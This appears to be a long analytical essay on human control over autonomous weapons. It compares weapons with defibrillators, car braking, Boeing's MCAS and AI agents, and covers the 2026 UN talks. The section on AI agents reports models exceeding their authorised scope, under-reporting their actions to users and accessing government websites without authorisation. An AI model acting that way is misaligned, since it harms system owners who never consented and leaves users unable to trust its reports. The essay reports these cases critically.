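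| There are plans for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| There are plans to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | The use of AI will be consistent with those principles |
| Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the legal review |

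Someone should ask about the weather radar at the third check before development, while a better receiver is still cheap. The tests before fielding are a second chance to ask. Three officials must agree, so any one of them can stop a weapon that the others want.

However, the checks leave a lot to the officials' discretion. The Department of Defense does not quantify how much human judgement is "appropriate", and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and the text sets no expiry date for a waiver.

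It is also hard to say whether this seemingly careful review has ever stopped or changed a weapon, because the public has no record of how officials apply it. Human Rights Watch (2023), which calls the waiver a loophole, quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense infers that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or any that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that by late 2023 the Pentagon would not say whether this had changed.

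A new way of buying weapons will put control over autonomous systems under more strain. Project Agincourt, which the Pentagon began in September 2026, is meant to bring companies and military units together to try out these systems. The Pentagon will use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which ones to buy in large numbers and which to drop, its leaders wrote in a letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that one joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment, which could make it reluctant to report test results that delay its own work.

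Evidence from combat is valuable because no test range is much like a war, but a count of destroyed radars, like the hit rates from Ukraine, leaves out harm to civilians. The 2023 directive at least limits trials in combat. Operational use counts as fielding, even for a prototype, while exercises and experiments don't. A company and a willing unit therefore could not lawfully skip the second approval by calling a combat mission a test.

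### Can early control make up for its absence later?

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how NATO forces plan air strikes, argues that the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on the last moment before an attack. A pilot may release a guided bomb through cloud that hides the target, at coordinates other people chose. By then, analysts have studied the building, lawyers have assessed the attack, specialists have picked the bomb and fuse, and a commander has approved the plan. The organisation as a whole may therefore have a lot of control over who dies, even though the pilot alone has little.

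Ekelhof mainly describes how armed forces work, but defenders of autonomous weapons can base an argument on her account. If most of the control over an ordinary air strike is exercised before the final stage, it seems arbitrary to reject a weapon only because nobody makes a decision at that stage. Careful design, testing and planning might protect the people in the valley better than a tired operator who can veto the strike.

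The comparison is limited because the analysts in Ekelhof's example studied the actual building. In the valley, engineers, lawyers and commanders may all have considered air-defence radars in general without anyone considering the particular radar the mechanics have parked beside. Adding more people at the early stages doesn't fix this gap.

Adding more checks also helps less than it seems to if the checkers rely on the same information. Suppose engineers, testers and lawyers each miss one fault in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 8 faults in 1,000. But if the testers and lawyers rely on the engineers' list of civilian transmitters, and the list leaves out weather radars, all three groups will probably miss the omission. In the worst case, where they always miss the same faults, 200 in 1,000 get through, as if only one group had checked.

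Critics add that responsibility weakens as more people share it, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Records help, since a signed test report shows who knew about weather radars and when. But as with embedded judgement, a complete file doesn't guarantee that anyone understood the whole weapon.

Work done at an early stage can replace some of the work needed later. Planners can establish that a model of radar is military, so the officer doesn't have to. Testers can give her error rates that she couldn't measure herself, and a lawyer can use them to set a minimum distance from civilian transmitters. She can exclude the airfield from the search area before launch, which protects it even if nobody is watching. A timer can stop the weapon without a supervisor's order, but only at a time someone chose in advance.

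People working at the early stages can't know facts that don't exist yet. A lawyer in the capital can't know that refugees will camp beside a radar next spring, and a tester can't know whether destroying a fifth radar will still have military value after the first four are destroyed. The commander who authorises the mission is responsible for judging the military advantage, and noticing later changes requires a supervisor or a sensor that can detect them. At the earlier stages, people can limit how much harm an unnoticed change could cause by choosing a small warhead or a short flight.

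Later stages also can't replace earlier ones. Even with a perfect communications link, a supervisor can't recall the munition if its engineers left out a recall command. An investigation can't undo harm to the people at this airfield, though it can protect people at the next one.

Control at the early stages is therefore enough only if the relevant facts are unlikely to change before the strike, or if the attack would still be acceptable after the worst plausible change. A search of an empty valley for a few minutes might pass this test, but a day-long search of a city would fail it, however thorough the documentation.

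### When a weapon needs a new approval

An approval covers the version of the weapon that was reviewed and its intended uses. The directive requires a new senior review if the software, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. This threshold is difficult to apply because the service that wants the weapon has to recognise when a change is substantial and resubmit the weapon for review.

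A new environment should require approval if it contains things that the trials didn't. Moving the munition from one desert to another may need only a few extra test flights, but moving it to a coast full of ships' radars requires new trials and a new legal opinion, even if the software is identical.

A new type of target should always require a new review. If an army changes the target profile of the same drone from radars to trucks, the old evidence is almost no help in predicting how often it will attack a civilian van. A change from objects to people is even more serious because it raises questions about surrender and dignity that reviewers of a radar-hunting weapon did not have to consider.

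The people who approve the weapon could decide beforehand how much software change they will accept. After each update, engineers would repeat a fixed set of trials, including flights past weather radars. The approval would lapse if the rate of wrongful matches rose above the agreed limit or the profile began using a new kind of signal. Smaller updates could go ahead the same day. Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 already require human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, as well as a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Such records would help reviewers see what has changed since the last approval.

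Soldiers may need a munition updated before a full review can be finished. If the enemy's radars start using a new signal tonight, pilots may die tomorrow because the munition no longer recognises those radars. That is a good reason for a fast, temporary approval with tighter limits, for example for 30 days and only in areas without civilian transmitters. Permanent approval should wait until the testers have done their work, which they can do during those 30 days.

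The directive's list of changes that require a new senior review doesn't include an unexplained error, although this may be the clearest warning of all. Suppose the munition dives on a barn that contains no transmitter. A commander could decide to carry on because one such mistake in 500 flights might be within the approved rate, but that rate came from trials in which the testers understood what the weapon was doing, and this error suggests that they missed something. The officer can draw her boundary to avoid the airfield once she knows about weather radars, but she doesn't know what else to avoid until someone finds out why the munition attacked the barn. The army should stop using it near buildings until then.

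## Machines that act on people without weapons

Some civilian machines also act on people without anyone approving the action first. Comparing them with weapons helps to separate general conditions for delegation from those that may matter only when a machine kills. For example, an army may stop using a munition after one unexplained strike, and the same rule would suit a lift or a heart implant. Respect between enemies may matter only for machines that kill.

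*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes that in every field, machines may do low-risk work alone but may only assist in high-risk operations, such as surgery or an attack by an autonomous weapon, where a person must make the final decision. Wood endorses the related idea that ways of controlling AI that are acceptable in war may be just as acceptable in hospitals and on roads, which are no riskier than war. But if an army required a person to approve every shot and a hospital applied the same rule to its heart implants, patients would die while the implants waited for approval.

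### A shock the patient agreed to in advance

Doctors place an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator in patients who are at high risk of sudden cardiac death. The device monitors the heartbeat and can treat a dangerously fast rhythm with a burst of small pulses or a painful electric shock. In the worst of these rhythms, the heart stops pumping blood. The patient soon passes out and dies within minutes unless something restores the heartbeat, so there is no time to consult a cardiologist.

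The device's equivalent of a target profile is mainly a heart rate above a set limit for a set time. A doctor chooses both numbers beforehand and can change them at a check-up. Wood's defence of limits set in advance fits this device better than it fits most weapons.

An implanted defibrillator sometimes gives an inappropriate shock, either because the heart is racing for a less dangerous reason or because the device mistakes electrical noise for a heartbeat. Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, followed 2,998 adults who received a defibrillator in Copenhagen between 2010 and 2020. Over a median of 4.3 years, 12.1 per cent had at least one appropriate shock and 2.7 per cent had at least one inappropriate shock. Adult rates are a poor guide to other patients, though, and *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators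 in Children* reports inappropriate shocks in 22 per cent of young patients, for reasons that included a fast heartbeat during exercise.

*Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* points out that when an appropriate shock from a defibrillator ends a fast heart rhythm, this proves that the device works technically, but not that the patient would otherwise have died. Death rates are a better test, and the evidence on them is mixed. A review by Yokoshiki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), *Current Status of Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators (ICDs)/Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy With Defibrillators (CRT‐Ds)*, cites a European study in which patients with a defibrillator had a 27 per cent lower death rate, although doctors may have chosen healthier patients for the implant. It also cites a Danish randomised trial that found no significant reduction in deaths among patients whose heart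 failure did not come from blocked arteries.

*Time to rethink ICD indications in non-ishaemic cardiomyopathy?* combines the Danish trial with two others and finds a 21 per cent lower death rate among patients with implanted defibrillators. It estimates that doctors in the Danish trial had to implant 23 devices to prevent one death in five years, and projects that the number might be 43 for patients on the best current drugs. If that projection is right, better drugs have weakened the case for delegating to the device, even though it works as well as ever.

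Speed matters less for defibrillators than doctors once thought. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* describes a study called PREPARE, in which setting the devices to wait longer and react less aggressively cut the share of patients shocked in the first year from 17 to 9 per cent, without an increase in fainting. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that 13 to 17 per cent of patients in early trials had inappropriate shocks, compared with 3 to 5 per cent in two later trials of better settings. A machine may therefore do better if it waits a few more seconds, even when a long delay would be fatal.

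The patient can't agree to a shock while unconscious, so she agrees beforehand to all the shocks her doctor's settings allow, including some mistaken ones. This resembles the officer's single decision about every radar in the valley, except that the patient is deciding about her own body. She can also change her mind and have a doctor switch the shocks off.

In practice this consent is often less informed than it should be. International guidelines tell doctors to discuss switching the device off before they implant it, but *'You can't start a car when there's no petrol left'* cites evidence that many do not. In a survey reported in *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators in Poland Compared with other European Countries*, only 31.4 per cent of Polish patients and 23.5 per cent of patients elsewhere had learned before the operation that the device could be switched off at the end of life.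 As a result, some patients receive painful shocks as they die. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* reports that when people with an active device die slowly of something else, up to a third receive shocks in their last 24 hours. The shocks may be technically correct, but the patient agreed to them years earlier, when she still had a good chance of recovering.

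*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* suggests using a mobile phone application to ask patients for consent again before the device shocks them. This could work for someone who feels well while the device registers a fast rhythm. It can't replace prior consent, because the patients who most need a shock may be unable to answer.

### Brakes that protect people who never agreed

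Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't done so. At 62 miles an hour, a car travels about 42 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver may need to react.

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found in 2017 that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as the same models without them. She later found that systems that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter, but made no measurable difference on unlit roads in the dark.

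The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes an American standard that would require new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The road safety regulator forecast that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Carmakers' representatives replied that it would frustrate drivers, raise prices and not really improve safety. On 24 November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, citing tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

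The brakes can also come on for no good reason. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in an American magazine for truck drivers, mentions truckers whose brakes reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to a guardrail on a bend. The regulator is investigating certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints, and some of these trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. The complaints don't give an error rate, because they don't show how far the trucks had driven or how many drivers never complained.

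Buyers have little choice about automatic emergency braking, because a 2024 NHTSA rule forbids switching it off except in narrow cases for law enforcement, according to BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*. A motorcyclist riding behind a truck with the system has no say in its use but may be killed if the truck brakes for a shadow.

Most people still accept emergency braking, with good reason. The motorcyclist faces a small new risk from the truck in front, but automatic brakes in the car behind him may save his life. He can also complain to the regulator, sue the manufacturer and vote for politicians who will change the rule. A public rule can therefore replace each person's consent to delegation if the people who bear the risk share in the benefit and have some say. The mechanics in the valley have no say in the rules of the army that attacks them,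 and delegation reduces their risk only if the alternative was a more dangerous attack.

### What went wrong with MCAS

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down.

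The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 a false reading set it off on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots raised the nose more than twenty times, and each time MCAS pushed it down again, until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

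Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The Lion Air pilots could have stopped it by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail, as another crew had done in the same aircraft the day before, but they were dealing with conflicting alarms and didn't know the software existed. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The Ethiopian pilots did cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail back by hand.

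MCAS had a narrow task and a defensible purpose, but it broke most of the other conditions that people propose for delegation:

- *Limits:* the designers limited each movement of the tail but not how often MCAS could repeat it, so small corrections added up to a dive.
- *Predictability:* one faulty sensor could make the software do the opposite of what the aircraft needed, and pilots who had never heard of it couldn't foresee this.
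- *Control:* the pilots had an off-switch but too little time and information to use it well.
- *Review:* Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had misled the regulator about MCAS.
- *Responsibility:* the company paid penalties and compensation, but a jury acquitted the only individual whom prosecutors charged.

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can always be overpowered by the pilots. An engineer could ask for the same three changes in a weapon. None of them is specific to killing, which suggests that they apply to any machine whose mistakes can be fatal.

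### AI agents and the limits people write for them

AI agents can read files, fill in forms, run programs and send messages on a user's behalf. The user usually states the limits in words, such as "update the customer records but don't contact anyone".

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model also fell short in reporting its actions to users. The second fault makes the first more dangerous, because a user who relies on the model's report may never learn that it exceeded its scope.

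A written limit tells an agent what it should do but doesn't prevent it from doing something else. The model processes the limit along with the task and everything else it encounters. It usually complies, but its response comes from training that also rewarded it for finishing difficult tasks. A bound holds even when the model's output is wrong. An agent whose account has no permission to send messages can't send one, however it interprets the instruction. A defibrillator is bounded in this way because its hardware can do very little except stimulate a heart.

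Engineers can't just train an agent to be as cautious as possible, because people want it to keep going when a task gets hard. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". Hard limits also restrict what an agent can do. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, and many of the jobs customers want done need the internet.

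Test results help, but they have the same weakness as a weapon's trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model does more than it is allowed to when given a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. If the test had 300 cases, the rule of three would still allow a true rate of up to about 1 per cent, or 1,000 breaches in 100,000 such tasks. The result also applies only to the version tested, and the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at staying in scope.

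Unlike the user, other people affected by an agent may not have chosen to use it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation. Australia learned of one June incident only in September, through an email to a public mailbox. A user can't consent for the owner of another computer, so an agent must stay within what both the user and the owner permit.

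Whether an action can be undone matters a great deal. A person can restore a file that an agent has moved to a recycling folder, but nobody can make a medical record private again once strangers have read it. In office work, delay is seldom worse than error, so agents can usually ask before doing anything permanent.

### What is different about weapons

| Machine | Who benefits | Who consented | Can people undo it? | How narrow is the task? | Is delay worse than error? |
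|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | The patient | The patient, beforehand | Pain passes, but a needless shock can in rare cases kill | Very narrow | Yes, after the first seconds |
| Emergency braking | People in the car and others on the road | Few individually, but a public rule applies | A false stop, yes; a crash, no | Very narrow | Often |
| MCAS | Passengers, crew and Boeing | Nobody who flew knew enough to consent | Only early, by pilots who knew how | Narrow, but with unlimited repetition | Rarely |
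| AI agent | The user | The user, but not owners of other systems | Sometimes | Often broad | Rarely |
| Munition that hunts radars | The attacking side | Nobody in the valley | No | Narrow if the user sets tight limits | Sometimes |

Three of these points are matters of degree, and a weapon can do better on them than a civilian machine. The deaths MCAS caused are as permanent as any death in war. A munition that recognises one type of radar has a narrower task than many office agents, and a ship's crew under missile attack has less time to react than most drivers.

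Weapons used against people differ decisively from defibrillators and brakes because they kill the person they select even when they work perfectly. A defibrillator that works perfectly saves its patient, and brakes that work perfectly hurt nobody. Better engineering can protect bystanders from a weapon, but it can't remove the harm to the person selected. Somebody has to justify that harm, which is why questions about surrender and dignity arise for such a weapon and not for a brake. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is closer to the brake in this respect, because it succeeds without hurting anyone. The munition in the valley falls between them, because it only has to destroy a radar but there may be people inside.

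Letting a machine act on people without their consent can be acceptable, as emergency braking shows, but consent can justify risks that would otherwise be unfair. A heart patient may accept a 2.7 per cent chance of a wrongful shock from a defibrillator because it may save her life. An army can't cite her choice to justify a similar error rate for villagers, who would bear the mistakes while its own soldiers gained most of the benefit.

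Professional soldiers arguably consent too, by joining an army whose enemies may lawfully attack them, but conscripts make no such choice, and even a volunteer keeps the right to surrender. A patient who no longer wants shocks can have a doctor switch them off. A soldier's nearest equivalent is surrender, which is useless against a machine that cannot recognise it.

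## Where governments and companies have drawn the line

Governments and manufacturers set the terms on which machines may act on villagers and soldiers in a war zone, whereas a heart patient can set her own. Governments agree that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether that law is enough and how much human control it requires.

### What each side would allow

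The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would allow the rest only against objects that are military by nature, within limits on place, time and number of attacks. It argues that without these limits users cannot be sure that every strike will be lawful. Many states support the same general structure of bans on some weapons and restrictions on others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a news release on the General Assembly's first meeting about these weapons, reported that more than 120 countries favoured negotiating a treaty with both bans and restrictions.

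Supporters of a treaty differ over which weapons it should ban. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban both weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Guterres's 2023 proposal may be narrower. He wanted to ban weapons that "function without human control or oversight, and which cannot be used in compliance" with humanitarian law, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. If a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned, an unsupervised drone would stay legal as long as an army could use it lawfully somewhere, such as over an empty sea.

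The United States, in a Pentagon directive, asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level varies by weapon, place and function. That is a fair reason not to require a person to approve every burst from a ship's gun, but the directive sets no minimum level of judgment for any weapon.

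Russia also calls human control important, but would let each state decide what form it takes. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate explained that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce the kind of harm that humanitarian law is meant to prevent. Arkin made a similar argument, but wanted a moratorium until the weapons met international standards. Under Russia's approach, a state could send a drone to search a city for a day and call the launch order its chosen form of control. Other states could still accuse it of an indiscriminate attack, but they would have no agreed standard of control to cite.

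According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in Geneva on 4 September that the words "control" and "human judgment" create no standard beyond existing humanitarian law. It said they also don't require constant, direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use. Türkiye has not joined the First Additional Protocol and doesn't want a new text to bind it to that treaty's rules indirectly. It also doesn't want its arms industry to have to share source code or training data.

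Türkiye has a good case against requiring constant control. Wood thinks limits set before launch can be enough, and even Roff and Moyes don't ask anyone to watch a weapon at every moment. Türkiye's position on self-protection is more worrying. It wants weapons to be free to perform autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. An uncrewed boat that fires on a fishing vessel for coming too close is protecting itself, but it has no crew whose lives could justify the shot.

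| Position | Conditions it adopts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Limits on targets, place, time and number; predictability; protection of civilians and people *hors de combat*; human control; dignity as a further reason to ban weapons that target people | Proof that the army needs to delegate |
| United States | Protection under existing law; human judgement; tests and time limits through its own directive | A fixed minimum for any of these; dignity; proof of need |
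| Russia | Protection under existing law; human control in a form each state chooses | Shared limits; a test of predictability; dignity; proof of need |
| Türkiye | Protection under the rules that already bind it; parameters that a person has authorised | A new standard of control; a test of predictability; dignity; proof of need |

The last column shows that none of the four requires an army to justify delegating in the first place. The duty of precautions comes closest, since it can require an attacker to choose the less harmful of two feasible weapons. But it would not stop an army from delegating just to save money if the alternative were no safer for civilians.

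### The text of September 2026

The expert group in Geneva spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years writing a "set of elements", provisions that a later agreement could use. Any of the CCW's 128 parties could block it. On Friday 4 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed that delegates "stop the clock", and they finished early on Saturday, although the report is dated Friday. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had accepted a common definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

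The definition had changed several times. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes a November 2024 version that covered systems able to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without a human user's intervention, and calls it similar to the Pentagon's definition. By December 2025, the working text of the GGE on LAWS referred to systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. On a strict reading this is narrower, because a weapon that selects and engages one of several tanks a person has already identified fits the first wording but not the second.

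Before the group adopted the final definition, the chair read out the understanding behind it. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, so the definition depends on what a weapon can do. The group did not adopt proposals from some delegations to base the definition on a weapon's main function or the purpose it was designed for.

This matters in practice for drones such as Anduril's Altius, which can work with or without an operator's decision on each target. Under the chair's reading, the Altius counts as an autonomous weapon however the operator uses it. This prevents a government from avoiding the rules by promising to use such a weapon only under supervision. The wide definition also places little burden on a careful army. Armies might complain that it covers many attacks in which a person made every important decision,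 but those are the attacks for which they can most easily show human control.

The definition makes an exception when people have chosen a "specific group of targets", such as a formation they have identified. The chair explained that a category of targets is not such a group if the weapon works out which objects belong to it. The officer in the valley has chosen a category, so her munition falls under the definition. The chair's explanation doesn't settle whether a tank formation is still a specific group if it scatters before the drones arrive.

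The final text kept a requirement of "control and human judgment", combining the campaigners' usual term, "control", with the American one, "judgment". Austria's delegate insisted that humans must always remain in control. Italy's delegate said that under the text people exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", which is what Türkiye wanted. The phrase is broad enough for all of them. It rules out a weapon that nobody controls in any sense, but a government can still argue that entering a few numbers days before the weapon acts counts as control.

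Human Rights Watch also welcomed restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In den Bosch listed measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, as well as measures on responsibility and accountability.

### What governments took out

The ICRC had praised the July draft for requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct what a weapon did and why, and explainability means that people can understand how it reached a result.

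The next draft came out on 3 September. According to the transcript of that day's debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Chile's delegate complained that explainability no longer had the same status as the other three. The draft also dropped a paragraph that had prohibited making weapons nobody could use lawfully. Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted losing it too. Norway's delegate called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that his country would find it hard to accept anything weaker.

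The text was weaker by the following night. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, and the adopted version mentions none of the four properties. It also omits ethical considerations and references to design and development. It covers only humanitarian law rather than international law as a whole. No country blocked it. Austria's delegate said afterwards that a few delegations had demanded some of the changes at the last minute.

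In a United Nations transcript of the drafting, one delegate said that words like "predictable" call for caution because engineers give each of these terms a separate technical meaning. The delegate said what matters is that a weapon is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That is a sensible reason to write "adequately predictable" into the text, but not to remove predictability altogether.

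Part of the condition remains under another name. In den Bosch said that people must be able to understand how they will use a weapon and what effects to expect in different circumstances. An army that launches a drone with no idea what it might hit would fail that requirement. The text no longer names the properties that testers would have to establish first. An officer might sincerely believe she understands her munition's effects, even though nobody has tested it near a weather radar.

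The other omissions affect different conditions:

- *Design and development:* a government could build and stockpile a weapon that has no lawful use without going against the text. Parties to the First Additional Protocol would still have to review it.
- *Law other than humanitarian law:* Panama's delegate had argued, in another United Nations transcript, that other branches of law also apply in armed conflict. The omission matters most for troops who police an occupied town.
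- *Ethical considerations:* the idea that killing by machine violates dignity even when it is lawful has lost its most obvious place in the text.

The narrower scope is reasonable for a text written under the CCW, because the treaty is about weapons in armed conflict and is a poor place for rules on policing. But no other forum has yet adopted rules for police use.

France named further gaps at the preparatory meeting, including legal reviews of modified weapons, details of how to test, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, which the 2025 working text had included. The lack of such limits is the most serious gap, because the restrictions an officer sets mean little if the weapon can change them. The American delegate agreed that the group needed more time on modified systems and on how the existing rules apply, and suggested that states voluntarily share how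 they carry out their duties. Sharing could reveal good practice, but the states with the worst practice are the least likely to volunteer.

### A mandate to "elaborate"

Most of the governments that wanted binding rules saw the September text as a basis for negotiating them. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its members. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly had passed an earlier resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions.

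The difference between 163 and 76 shows how much depends on the question. A state can vote for a resolution in New York without committing itself to anything specific, and the "instrument" it wants may be only a political declaration. The votes are good evidence that most governments want some kind of agreement, but weaker evidence that they would all accept a ban on weapons that target people.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a mandate to finish the negotiations within one year.

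The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Its president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties instructed the expert group to "elaborate", or develop, an instrument over the next two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the president expects the talks to separate weapons that humanitarian law allows states to prohibit from those they can only regulate. The two-tier approach is therefore still under consideration, but the parties have not agreed which weapons belong in which tier.

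Accounts of who resisted a binding treaty don't fully match. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition and obstructed the talks from the first day, while American diplomats looked for a compromise but hesitated to accept binding rules. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Both may be true, because governments can negotiate a non-binding text. The Antena 3 article also says that China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one.

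The consensus rule lets one country block the other 127, so some campaigners would rather negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa all warned in September against moving or dividing the talks. South Korea argued that rules need all the major powers to be effective, and India argued that parallel sets of rules would conflict. A treaty without Russia or the United States would leave two of the leading developers free to continue. But the mine ban seems to have helped even without some military powers, so a treaty that some major powers reject could still be useful. If the next two years end with another text that each government interprets in its own way, the argument for leaving Geneva will be much stronger.

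### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Several governments have been far more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them.

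The American promise of 2022 goes further than the statement by Biden and Xi because it also covers the information a president uses to decide. A leader who has a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles may have only as much control over the decision as the Patriot crews had over theirs. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because ground radars, which were independent of the satellites, had not confirmed it. He also understood how the system might fail. If software had combined the satellite and radar data into a single high-confidence warning, he would have had much less reason to doubt it.

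These commitments are easier to make than a rule for conventional weapons. A nuclear power gives up little by promising that its leader will decide, since few leaders want to hand that decision to anyone or anything else. But in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed its leaders, though most accounts say a small crew in a bunker still had to act before missiles could be launched.

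The nuclear commitments are political promises that outsiders can't verify. They require human control and leave almost everything else to the person in charge. A president could order a strike that kills a million civilians and still keep the promise. A human decision wouldn't make that strike acceptable, so human control can't be enough to justify the use of conventional weapons either.

### Limits that companies set

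Companies can also refuse to supply their technology for certain uses. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. It dropped that promise in February 2025, citing international competition and the need for companies and democratic governments to work together on national security. A company can change a policy like this quickly and without consulting the people it protects.

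Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, tried to limit how the Pentagon could use them. It had agreed to supply Claude for uses including intelligence analysis and military planning, but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its suppliers allow any lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in February that current AI models were not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He didn't object to such weapons in principle, and said they might one day be important for national defence.

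The Pentagon said it did not want to use Claude for either purpose. It objected that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, a measure meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Neither ruling was a final judgment.

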